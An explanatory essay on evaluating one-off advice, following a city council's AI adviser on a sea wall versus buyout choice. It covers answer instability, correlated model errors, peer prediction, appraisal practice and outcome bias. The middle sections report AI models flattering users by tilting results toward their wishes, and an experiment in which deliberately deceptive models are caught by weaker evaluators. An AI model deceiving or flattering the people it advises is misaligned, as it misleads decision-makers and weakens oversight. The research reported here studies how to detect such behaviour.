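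The recommendation should stay the same in the first four tests. In the fifth, the adviser's answer should shift in the direction the changed facts support. For example, if the estimated cost of the wall falls from $600 million to $300 million, the 80% probability that the buyout is cheaper should fall too. The fifth test is needed because an adviser that recommends the buyout whatever the facts would pass the first four.

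Fluri and colleagues ran a test of the fifth kind on GPT-3.5-turbo, asking it to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, use a similar sequence to grade a single recommendation. They first repeat, reword or reorder the question, and if the recommendation changes, it has no warrant. If it stays the same, they make the situation more specific, for example by adding that half the residents rent their homes. If the recommendation changes at this stage, it has only conditional warrant. They then move to broader or related situations, such as coastal districts in general. A recommendation that changes there has basic warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant.

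For six of the seven models tested, recommendations with higher grades were significantly more likely to be ones people agreed on. People can agree on a bad choice, so this doesn't show that recommendations with higher grades are more likely to be correct. A grade of conditional warrant could still be very useful to the council. For example, if the advice changes when half the residents are tenants, the staff should find out how many residents are tenants before the vote.

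### How much AI answers vary

An AI adviser can fail even the first test, which is to give the same answer when asked the same question again. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real court cases and asked leading models which side should win. The same model sometimes named different winners when the identical question was repeated, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

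To measure the effect of rewording, a tester has to subtract this background variation. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did so for 25 AI judges, which are models that assess texts. When the judges chose the better of two texts, rewording the instruction reduced agreement by three to five percentage points more than repeating it did. When they rated a summary's coherence from one to five, the difference was 18 points. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating 92% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 74% when it was reworded.

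How a probability is worded has a larger effect on advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about 240 decisions in medicine, finance, careers and law. One version of a question might give a 60% chance of success, and the other a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers changed between versions in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% were reversals between yes and no. Most often, a model was uncertain when the wording was positive and said no when it was negative. In a smaller test, putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the changes from 34% to 7%. The council's staff could state both figures every time.

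Irrelevant details often change an AI model's verdict. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how many verdicts per 100 such details changed, beyond chance. For five models from 2026, emotional tone changed 29 to 38 verdicts, while a claim that most people preferred one answer changed one to six. Over twelve such tests, the median 2026 model changed 9.7 verdicts per 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o from 2024, so newer models are not clearly more consistent.

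The user's wishes are another irrelevant fact. According to *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), the models that analyse data most accurately under neutral instructions are often the most likely to shift their results towards what the user seems to want. The staff should ask the question without mentioning the council's preferences, then add "the mayor favours the wall" in one session to see whether the advice changes.

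### The noise audit

In a full noise audit, several judges independently assess the same cases, and the auditor measures how much their answers differ. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answers, because the differences between the judges' answers don't depend on them.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains the terms that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use, with examples from cancer treatment. Level noise is a consistent difference between judges, as when one doctor always marks out a larger area for radiation than another. Pattern noise arises when judges respond differently to particular cases. It includes occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness. The square of total noise is the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern noise, so level noise of 6 points and pattern noise of 8 points make total noise of 10. Separating level noise from pattern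 noise requires several cases. The staff couldn't tell from the buyout alone whether a model always favours buyouts or favours this one in particular.

For a small audit of one adviser, the staff could write four versions of the question and ask each five times. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes a similar protocol for 21 AI judges, with three to five runs per item and both orders of the options. The protocol also turns off caching, which could return a stored answer instead of a new one.

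Suppose the adviser's probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 points between repeats and 8 points between wordings. Averaging the 20 answers reduces the noise to about 4 points. Asking one version 20 times would leave it at about 8, because repeating a question doesn't average out the effect of its wording. Neither method removes bias. If every version of the question leads the adviser to underestimate the cost of moving people, the average will reflect that error.

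Unanimous answers also don't rule out inconsistency. An adviser that recommends the buyout 20 times out of 20 could still recommend the wall up to 14% of the time (at 95% confidence).

### Testing an evaluator without known answers

In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2026) designed the No-Data Algorithm to test whether an evaluator can correctly sort items into two groups, not just whether its answers are stable. The test needs no correctly sorted examples. It assumes that a written list of yes-or-no criteria and a rule for combining them determine the right answer for every item.

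In each round, the evaluator must produce a second item similar to the one it is judging and label it. A verifier then picks one of two checks at random: whether the parts of the two items match, criterion by criterion, or whether the full list of criteria gives the same results for both. A bluffing evaluator can prepare an item that passes one check, but not both.

De Wynter's proof puts the chance that a bluffer survives at 1/4 per round, or 1 in 64 after three rounds. (A bluffer that could always prepare perfectly for one of the challenges would survive half the rounds, or 1 in 8 after three, so the result depends on how the proof models cheating.)

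In one experiment, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. On criteria it knew how to apply, it passed the consistency challenges for about 87% of the answers and agreed with human labels 76% of the time. On criteria it didn't know, it passed them for about 1% and agreed with human labels 52% of the time, little better than guessing. But passing doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts, even when the criteria are clear. In a simpler experiment with strings of ones and zeros, a small decision-tree model passed for every item but labelled only 62% correctly.

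The council could use the algorithm if it had an AI sort the 3,000 homes by whether they qualify for extra compensation under written rules. But it has no such rules for choosing between the wall and the buyout. To write them, the staff would have to decide how to weigh the value of a neighbourhood against a saving in cost, which is a large part of what the council wanted advice about.

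## Comparing several advisers when nobody knows the answer

The council's adviser may be consistent and still wrong, so the staff put the question to two more AI models from different companies, a panel of coastal engineers, and a panel of housing officials. All three models recommend the buyout, and both panels recommend the wall.

Suppose each of the five advisers is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the council starts out undecided. Two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one vote for the buyout and a 70% probability that it is the better option. But three models that learned from much of the same text are unlikely to make independent errors.

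### The effective number of opinions

Suppose n advisers estimate the cost of the wall. Their errors are typically the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates then reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent estimates would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Advisers whose errors are uncorrelated each count in full, but ten advisers whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5 count as only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent advisers. If each is typically off by $100 million, the average of their estimates is off by about $74 million, compared with about $32 million for ten independent advisers. Adding more advisers barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is two.

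The formula comes from survey statistics. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that a set of dependent sources is worth fewer independent ones. To estimate r, the staff need questions with known answers, because otherwise they can't tell which answers are wrong.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Researchers have found that models' errors are highly correlated on questions with answer keys. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

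Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Differences in question difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

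The pattern holds for newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company, and each of Kohli's three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but its 21 judges were still equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

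Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But on one test, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another test, the mixed panel did better.

A majority can also outvote the one adviser who is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 models. At least one model got the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. A model's confidence may not show whether it is right. In a small exploratory test on hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were highly confident in the wrong answers they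 shared.

### Recounting the council's votes

Suppose that, with probability 0.56, something the council's three AI models share makes them all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise each model answers independently, again with 70% accuracy. The errors of any two models then have a correlation of 0.56. The three models' unanimous support for the buyout multiplies the odds in its favour by 3.0, whereas three independent votes would multiply them by 12.7.

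| Assumption | Probability that the buyout is better |
|---|---|
| All five advisers are independent | 70% |
| The models' errors correlate at 0.56 and the panels are independent | 36% |
| The two panels' errors also correlate at 0.56 | 51% |

The same five votes can therefore favour either option or neither. The panels may well share errors too, since both work for the city and have read the same flood report. Nobody has measured these correlations for decisions like this one, and the 0.56 comes from a much simpler task.

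Disagreement is still a useful warning. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when the models were unanimous and 63.1% of the time when they were not. If the staff had asked only the three AI models, they would have missed that warning.

### Scoring advisers against each other

The staff could score each adviser by how well its answers predict the other advisers' answers, instead of counting votes. This method, called peer prediction, doesn't require knowing the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) to reward people for honest reviews of things like products and research proposals.

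In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A buyer has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still put the chance that the next buyer has a good one at 54%. If reviewers earned a reward for agreeing with each other, this buyer would do better to lie and report a good experience.

Peer prediction removes that temptation by turning each review into a forecast of another buyer's review. A bad review becomes a 54% forecast that the other review will be good, and a good review becomes a 71% forecast. The reviewer's score is the logarithm of the forecast probability for what the other buyer reported. After a bad experience, an honest report has an expected score of −0.69 and a false one −0.75. Reviewers can therefore expect a higher score if they are honest, provided the other buyer is honest too.

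To make these forecasts, the scorer has to know how common good products are and how often buyers like them. A website with thousands of old ratings can estimate both, but the council has none for sea walls and buyouts.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't require the scorer to know these probabilities. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. The score has two parts, set out by Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*:

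- The information score is the logarithm of the share of people who gave the same answer, divided by the share the group predicted. It is positive if the answer is more common than predicted.
- The prediction score measures how close the person's prediction came to the actual shares. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose the staff ask ten local experts whether most owners will refuse the city's first offer. Four say yes, and each predicts that 30% of the group will say yes. Six say no, and each predicts that 15% will say yes. The method combines the predictions with a geometric mean, which gives 19.8% for yes and 78.6% for no.

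| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 19.8% | ln(0.40/0.198) = 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| No | 60% | 78.6% | ln(0.60/0.786) = −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.45 |

"Yes" gets the higher score although most of the group said no. This scoring can reward people who know something the others don't. If four of the experts have talked to the owners, they may expect to be outvoted, while the other six don't know that anyone disagrees. A related rule, the "surprisingly popular" algorithm, would also give yes as the group's answer.

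The score encourages honesty because people's own views are evidence about what others think. People who believe the owners will refuse usually give a higher estimate of how many others believe it than people who disagree do. The group's combined prediction includes the lower estimates from those who disagree, so each person can expect their own answer to be more common than predicted.

But an honest answer can still be wrong. Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a model against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They treated a group of the model's responses to each question as the respondents. The share of answers that changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. They note that their method draws on the model's own beliefs, not on the correct answer. The score therefore gives the model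 no incentive to correct a sincere but false belief.

### What the methods assume

Both methods depend on conditions that are easier to meet with thousands of product reviews than with one decision:

- Each person has private information that depends on the truth, so that one person's information helps predict another's.
- Everyone starts from the same beliefs about how likely the possible answers are, which is called a common prior.
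- There is enough data. Peer prediction in its original form needs a history from which to estimate the probabilities, and the truth serum needs many respondents. Later versions work with small groups or compare answers across several questions.

Even then, honesty is not the only stable outcome. In the product example, suppose every buyer reports a good experience no matter what happened. Each report is scored as a 71% forecast that the other review will be good. The other review is always good, so everyone scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if everyone were honest. Buyers therefore score higher with reviews that contain no information, and no buyer can gain by being the only honest one.

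Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, notes that such equilibria can reward participants at least as much as telling the truth. The truth serum has a milder form of the same weakness. When its two parts have equal weight, the scores add up to zero, so a group that agrees to say no and to predict that everyone will say no gets the same average score as an honest group. AI models could end up in a similar position without any agreement. If training had taught them all to respond that both options have merits, their answers would predict each other very well but give the council no information.

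### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction as a way for a small model to evaluate much larger ones. The small model first estimates the probability that one large model will give a particular answer. It then reads a second large model's answer and estimates again. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If the estimate rises from 1% to 2%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

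Subtracting the first estimate solves much of the problem of empty answers. If every model always says the same thing, an expert that knows this can predict the answer without help, so nobody gets a reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with a common prior, answering honestly is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward.

The researchers used about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects and kept the correct answers only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

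In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive, then checked whether the scores distinguished the two groups. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times, and it generally became more resistant to deception as the gap grew. They explain this by comparing the judge to a juror. A juror who can work out the case alone hardly needs a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps much more than a dishonest one.

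The same trend appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval. But all of these models are small by current standards, and the method can fail when deception is common. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. A smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

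The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. On general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Judging what a neighbourhood is worth to its residents is probably more like the humanities than mathematics.

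### From ranking advisers to judging one answer

A peer-prediction score can identify the better adviser over many questions and still be wrong about any one of them. In one of the more successful pairings, a 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model a higher score than the deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions. At that rate, the honest copy would win the majority of 25 independent questions more than 99% of the time, but the deceptive copy would still have about a one-in-five chance of winning any single question.

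The scores are even less informative about whether a single answer is correct. The highest correlation Qiu and colleagues found between an answer's peer-prediction score and its correctness was 0.19. They point out that such correlations tend to be low when one of the two measures has only two values, in this case right or wrong. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.50.

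The choice between the wall and the buyout also breaks the assumptions behind the method. The council has five advisers, and they have little private information because they have all read the same reports. The engineers and housing officials probably don't share a prior either. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied group can make up for different priors, but the numbers are far out of reach. With two possible answers and fairly modest disagreement, their formula asks for about 1,300 participants and as many experts. (This many is enough for the guarantee, and fewer might do.)

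Adding more advisers wouldn't correct errors they all share. If every model has learned from the same sources that buyouts are cheap, their answers will predict each other just as well as if buyouts really were cheap. Peer prediction can't distinguish these situations because it only compares answers with each other.

The staff can still use it on the smaller questions within the decision, such as how long demolition will take or which streets will flood first. With a few hundred of these questions, they could rank the three AI models before any results come in, then check the ranking against the first results, as they would with performance weights. The ranking would help them decide which model to consult most.

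One idea behind the method is that a better-informed adviser can often predict what a less-informed one will say. The staff can apply this to the main question by asking each side to predict the other's recommendation and main reason. Suppose the engineers correctly predict that the models will compare the wall with dams, and can explain why this wall is different, but the models don't predict that explanation. The engineers may then have information that the models lack. The staff can give that information to each model in a new session and see whether it still recommends the buyout.

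## How valuers appraise one-off assets

If the council votes for the buyout, it will have to make an offer for every building in the district. Recent sales of similar homes are a good guide for most of the 3,000 homes. But suppose the district also has a privately owned ice rink, and nobody has sold a rink in the city for thirty years. The city and the owner still need a figure they can defend in court.

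Professional valuers, whom Americans call appraisers, estimate the value of rinks, paintings and private companies. Like the council's adviser, they give opinions on one-off cases. But some of the assets they value later sell, so researchers can measure how far off those opinions were.

### Three approaches to value

In the market approach, valuers start with the prices of comparable assets and adjust them for differences. In the cost approach, they estimate what it would cost to build a substitute today, deduct for age and outdated features, and add the price of the land. In the income approach, they estimate what a buyer would pay now for the money the asset should earn in the future.

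Valuers can estimate an asset's value from the income it should earn, what it cost to make, or the sales of similar assets, but few assets suit all three methods. Most paintings earn nothing, and the price of canvas and paint is no guide to their value, so valuers rely on sales of other works, preferably by the same artist and of similar size, date and subject. For a private company, they can forecast profits, compare it with similar companies that have sold, or add up what it owns and subtract its debts.

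When a company's future is too uncertain for a single profit forecast to mean much, a valuer can list several possible futures, value the company in each and weight the results by probability. By this method, a firm with a 30% chance of being worth $40 million, a 50% chance of $10 million and a 20% chance of nothing is worth $17 million, before any discount for delay or risk. In its *IVS Exposure Draft Summary and Consultation Questions* (2026), the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), which writes widely used standards for the profession, proposes new text on these scenario-based methods and a section on "calibration". Unlike forecasters, valuers use this word to mean choosing a model's inputs so that it reproduces the price in a real deal, then updating those inputs for later valuations.

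### Valuing the ice rink

All three approaches work for the rink, though none works well.

For the cost approach, the valuer estimates that a new rink of 5,000 square metres would cost $2,400 per square metre, or $12 million. The building is 20 years into a 50-year life, so the valuer deducts 40%, which leaves $7.2 million. The valuer deducts another $700,000 because the cooling plant uses more power than a modern one. The land, at a price that already reflects the flooding, adds $1.5 million, which brings the total to $8 million.

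For the market approach, the valuer finds three rinks that sold in other cities. The valuer adjusts a rink's sale price down for each respect in which the rink was better than the city's, and up for each respect in which it was worse.

| Rink | Price per m² | Date of sale | Condition | Location | Flood risk | Adjusted price per m² | Value of the city's rink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,400 | +5% | 0 | 0 | −15% | $1,260 | $6.3 million |
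| B | $1,250 | +10% | +5% | +5% | −15% | $1,313 | $6.6 million |
| C | $2,000 | 0 | −10% | −20% | −15% | $1,100 | $5.5 million |

The valuer needs evidence for each adjustment. The 15% for flood risk might come from comparing pairs of similar buildings on either side of the flood line. Rink A is the best guide because it needed the least adjustment. Rink B's price changed by just 5% overall, but only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancelled out.

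For the income approach, the valuer estimates that the rink could earn its owner $540,000 a year in rent after expenses. Investors in similar leisure buildings expect about 9% a year, so the valuer divides $540,000 by 0.09 to get a value of $6 million. The result is sensitive to that rate. At 8% the rink would be worth $6.75 million, and at 10% it would be worth $5.4 million.

The valuer now has three figures: $8 million, $6.3 million and $6 million. The last step, reconciliation, is to explain why they differ and decide how much weight to give each. The $8 million cost figure mistakenly has no deduction for flood damage to the building, while the other two allow for flooding, so a simple average of $6.8 million would carry over the error. Taking 15% off the building's $6.5 million lowers the cost figure to about $7 million. A buyer at that price would earn 7.7% a year, less than investors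 want, so the valuer gives cost the least weight and settles on $6.2 million.

The three approaches are less independent than they look. The cost and market figures now both use the 15% flood deduction, so if the right deduction is 30%, both are about $1 million too high even though they agree.

### What another valuer can check

A reviewer can't judge the $6.2 million without knowing what kind of value it represents. Market value is roughly what a willing and well-informed buyer would pay a willing seller, with neither under pressure and after proper marketing. The valuer still has to choose whether to count the effect of the buyout, because no ordinary buyer will want the rink after the city announces its plan. A valuer who assumed the rink would close in three years would value its remaining income at about $1.4 million. Compensation rules in many countries require the valuer to ignore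 the effect of the public scheme itself. The report therefore has to state the basis of value and any such assumption, since either can matter more than all the adjustments in the table.

The valuer also keeps a file with the sales, the calculations and the reasons for each adjustment. Another valuer should be able to follow it and see where they would have decided differently. In this case, they could ring the buyer of rink A, or object that the 15% came from houses, not large halls.

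US federal law requires appraisals connected with federally regulated lending to follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP) and to be reviewed for compliance, as cited in Virginia Register's *Real Estate Appraiser Board Rules and Regulations*. In California, a reviewer who signs a review accepts responsibility for it, according to the Bureau of Real Estate Appraisers' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

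The IVSC's draft also distinguishes quality controls from reviews. As acts.co.za's *IVSC Issues Exposure Draft for New Quality Control Standard IVS 107* (2026) explains, quality controls run throughout the valuation and must be complete before the client gets the report, while a review usually comes afterwards from a third party. The council would want both, because a review that arrives after the vote can't change the result.

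### How close appraisals come to sale prices

*How Accurate Are Commercial Real Estate Appraisals?* (Cannon and Cole, 2011) compared appraisals of American investment properties with their sale prices between 1984 and 2010. Appraisals from two quarters before the sale were on average more than 12% above or below the sale price. An error of that size on the rink would be about $740,000.

Cannon and Cole found that portfolio values were off by 4% to 5%, even though overestimates and underestimates should largely cancel out across a big portfolio. Appraisals lagged behind the market, so they were too low when it was strong and too high when it was weak. Because valuers work from past sales, many of them are wrong in the same direction at the same time. A second valuer using the same sales would probably repeat the error.

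These figures are only a rough measure of accuracy. Prices can move between the appraisal and the sale, which makes valuers look less accurate than they are. But owners may refuse offers well below the appraised value, so some of the worst overestimates are never compared with a sale price. Special-purpose buildings like the rink also sell less often than offices and warehouses, so there is less evidence about how accurately valuers appraise them.

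### The price the client wants

When someone buys a home in the United States, the lender usually orders an appraisal after the buyer and seller have agreed on a price, and the appraiser sees the contract. An appraisal below that price can reduce the loan and end the deal, which nearly everyone involved wants to complete. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Kenney and colleagues, 2017) found that about 30% of the appraisals in its sample exactly matched the contract price and fewer than 10% were below it.

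If appraisers' estimates were independent and as likely to be low as high, about half would be below the contract price. Some clustering around that price is reasonable, because the price a buyer has agreed to pay is good evidence of what a home is worth. But independent estimates seem unlikely to match the contract price to the dollar so often.

A valuer can favour a client without inventing anything. A valuer hired by the rink's owner can argue that nobody could replace the rink for less than its cost and recommend close to $8 million. The city's valuer can argue that a buyer would care only about the income and recommend $6 million or less. Even if both documented their work well, the bias would be in how much weight they gave each approach, which is the step that depends most on judgement.

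Automated valuation can still rely on the contract price. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back much of the American mortgage market, let some lenders skip the appraisal. The US rule on automated valuation, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), explains that the lender submits the contract price, or an estimated value if the owner is refinancing, and the company's own models help determine whether that figure is acceptable. In 2023 Fannie Mae began replacing the term "appraisal waiver" with "value acceptance", which is accurate because the lender learns that the price was acceptable but doesn't get an independent estimate of the home's value.

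The council could make the same mistake by asking its engineers whether the adviser's buyout estimate looks reasonable. The engineers should write down their own estimate before they see the adviser's.

### When a machine values paintings

In *Biased Auctioneers*, Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict auction prices from pictures of artworks and other information about them. They then compared its valuations with the estimates that auction houses publish before a sale.

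LeCompte's *Neural Network Software Valuation of Fine Art* summarises a 2019 draft of the study. The network learned from about 985,000 auctions between 2008 and 2014, then valued works from 104,000 auctions in the first half of 2015. The auction houses' specialists were better overall, with estimates that accounted for 88% of the variation in prices, compared with 75% for the network's valuations.

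The network's valuations still revealed mistakes in the specialists' estimates. When its valuation was higher than the auction house's estimate, the work tended to sell for much more relative to that estimate and was less likely to go unsold. Aubry and colleagues also found that the errors were predictable, because auction houses repeatedly made similar errors about the same artists and each house had persistent errors of its own.

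A less accurate adviser can be worth consulting if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the specialists are typically off by 20% and the machine by 30%, and their errors are independent. The best weighted average of their estimates would typically be off by about 17%.

Some of the auction houses' errors may be deliberate. A house can publish a low estimate to attract bidders, or a high one to persuade an owner to sell through it rather than a rival. When estimates are partly sales tools, a machine with no stake in the sale has an easy advantage. The council's engineers may also have their own reasons to favour a wall.

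Whether machine learning helps most with unusual works is less clear. An early draft by Aubry and colleagues said it was particularly helpful where prices are very uncertain. But the abstract of the published paper reports that machine learning's relative contribution was higher for artists whose prices were lower and less spread out. If the published result is the better guide, machine learning helps more with ordinary works than with a masterpiece that has no close match.

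Each painting is unique, but the network had nearly a million earlier sales to learn from. There are far too few past choices between sea walls and buyouts to train a similar model.

### What the rules require of AI valuations

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value property around the world, has rules for AI that took effect on 9 March 2026. Pullinger and Rowlands (2025), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, set them out. When an AI output has a material effect on a surveyor's work, the surveyor has to decide whether it is reliable and record in writing:

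- any assumptions behind that decision
- the main concerns about reliability, including the underlying data, and the reason for each
- whether anything could reduce those concerns
- how they affect the output as a whole, and whether it is fit for its intended purpose.

A qualified, named surveyor must write or supervise this record and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output isn't fit for use, the firm has to tell the client in writing and explain why. It also has to tell clients beforehand when and why it will use AI. A firm that produces valuations in bulk doesn't need a written decision for each one, but must regularly check a random sample.

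Before buying an AI system, the firm must ask the supplier about the accuracy of its training data and any known gaps in it. If the supplier won't answer, the firm records the missing information as a risk and can still go ahead. It must also record how far anyone has tested the system in practice, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy. A firm could comply fully while using a poor model, as long as a surveyor had written down why it seemed good enough.

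The current edition of the International Valuation Standards took effect on 31 January 2025. *Navigating the Rise of AI in Valuation*, published by the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), concludes that under this edition, AI can support valuers but cannot replace their judgement. The draft of the next edition, open for comment until 30 April 2026, would add requirements for valuers who make significant use of AI, covering the agreed scope of work, the data, the models, the valuer's records and the final report. It would also give quality control its own chapter, and IVSC asked respondents whether such controls should be mandatory. The wording could still change before IVSC publishes the final text, which it plans to do on 31 January 2027, with the new edition taking effect a year later.

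The US rule, which took effect on 1 October 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note*, 2025), is narrower. It covers lenders, and companies that turn mortgages into securities, when they use a computer model to value a borrower's main home for certain decisions. They must have controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, require random testing and reviews, and comply with anti-discrimination law.

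The agencies let each institution decide how to meet these aims. Several commenters wanted an independent body to test the models. The agencies agreed in the Federal Register notice that such testing could help, but they didn't require it. The rule doesn't cover models that only check a finished appraisal or monitor existing loans. It also wouldn't apply to a city making its own buyout offers, or to the rink, because it isn't a home.

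Hogan (2026), in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers*, reports that the Appraisal Standards Board has adopted an opinion on how USPAP, the US appraisal standards, applies when appraisers use technology. It replaces two older opinions. TALCB, the Texas appraisal regulator, said the first draft covered AI, machine learning, regression software and automated valuation models.

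### Advice with no market price

The council can copy several of these habits even though nobody will buy or sell its decision. Stating the basis may be the most useful. The adviser's 80% is the probability that the buyout would cost the city less, so it leaves out costs to anyone else. If each household would lose $50,000 that the city doesn't compensate, counting those losses would add $150 million to the cost of the buyout. The council should settle whose costs count before it sees how the choice affects the answer.

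Reconciliation also works without a sale. The valuer found the missing flood deduction by tracing a gap between estimates to its cause. The staff can do the same for the buyout by comparing a detailed budget with a forecast from comparable projects, and finding the cause of any gap before choosing a figure.

The council could adopt the RICS record almost unchanged. A named official would write down what worries them about the recommendation, what could reduce each worry and whether the advice is fit to use, and then sign the record. Random checks suit the AI's valuations of the 3,000 homes. If 5% of the valuations contain a serious error, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random checks can't be used on the choice between the wall and the buyout, because it is a single output.

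Valuers' adjustments are harder to apply to the council's decision. A valuer can defend a 15% deduction for flood risk by pointing to what buyers paid, but no sales show how much to deduct for breaking up a neighbourhood. If the staff choose a figure, they should label it as the council's value judgement and show how much it would have to change to alter the recommendation.

Valuers also know roughly how large their errors are, because some buildings sell and the prices can be compared with the valuations. Appraisers matched the contract price even though they worked under professional standards and signed their reports. Researchers noticed the pattern only because they could compare thousands of appraisals with contract prices. A similar bias towards the adviser's answer could go unnoticed in the council's files.

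The staff can measure how much seeing the AI's figure pulls engineers' estimates toward it, without knowing any right answers. They could choose forty smaller estimates, such as demolition costs and moving times, and have two engineers make each one separately. A coin toss would decide which engineer sees the AI's figure before estimating. If the estimates from engineers who saw the figure are consistently closer to it than the others, the council will know how much of the engineers' agreement with the AI to discount.

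## Judging the reasoning behind a recommendation

The council can also ask the adviser for its reasons and examine them before the vote, without waiting fifty years for results. Intelligence agencies, courts and company boards review reasoning too, because they often have to act before anyone can check the conclusion. Reviewers can find missing evidence, hidden assumptions and mistakes in arithmetic. They are less able to show that the recommendation is right, because sound reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, and an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

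### Good decisions and bad luck

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its result. In the first experiment, 20 students read about medical decisions and received all the information the decision-maker had. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The operation looks reasonable on expected years of life alone, since a 92% chance of 15 more years averages 13.8, compared with 10 without surgery.

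The students rated the decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the doctor made the decision and the man survived, the average rating was 0.85. When he died, it was −0.05. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

Every student saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The bias was larger: people rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. It appeared even among the 44 people who said that the outcome shouldn't count. However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm a related finding, that chance outcomes change how ethical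 people think a decision was.

In Baron and Hershey's experiments with bets for money, people also rated a choice more highly if the rejected option turned out badly. The city will never learn how the option it rejected would have turned out, but if a wall fails in a neighbouring town, the buyout may look wiser than it was.

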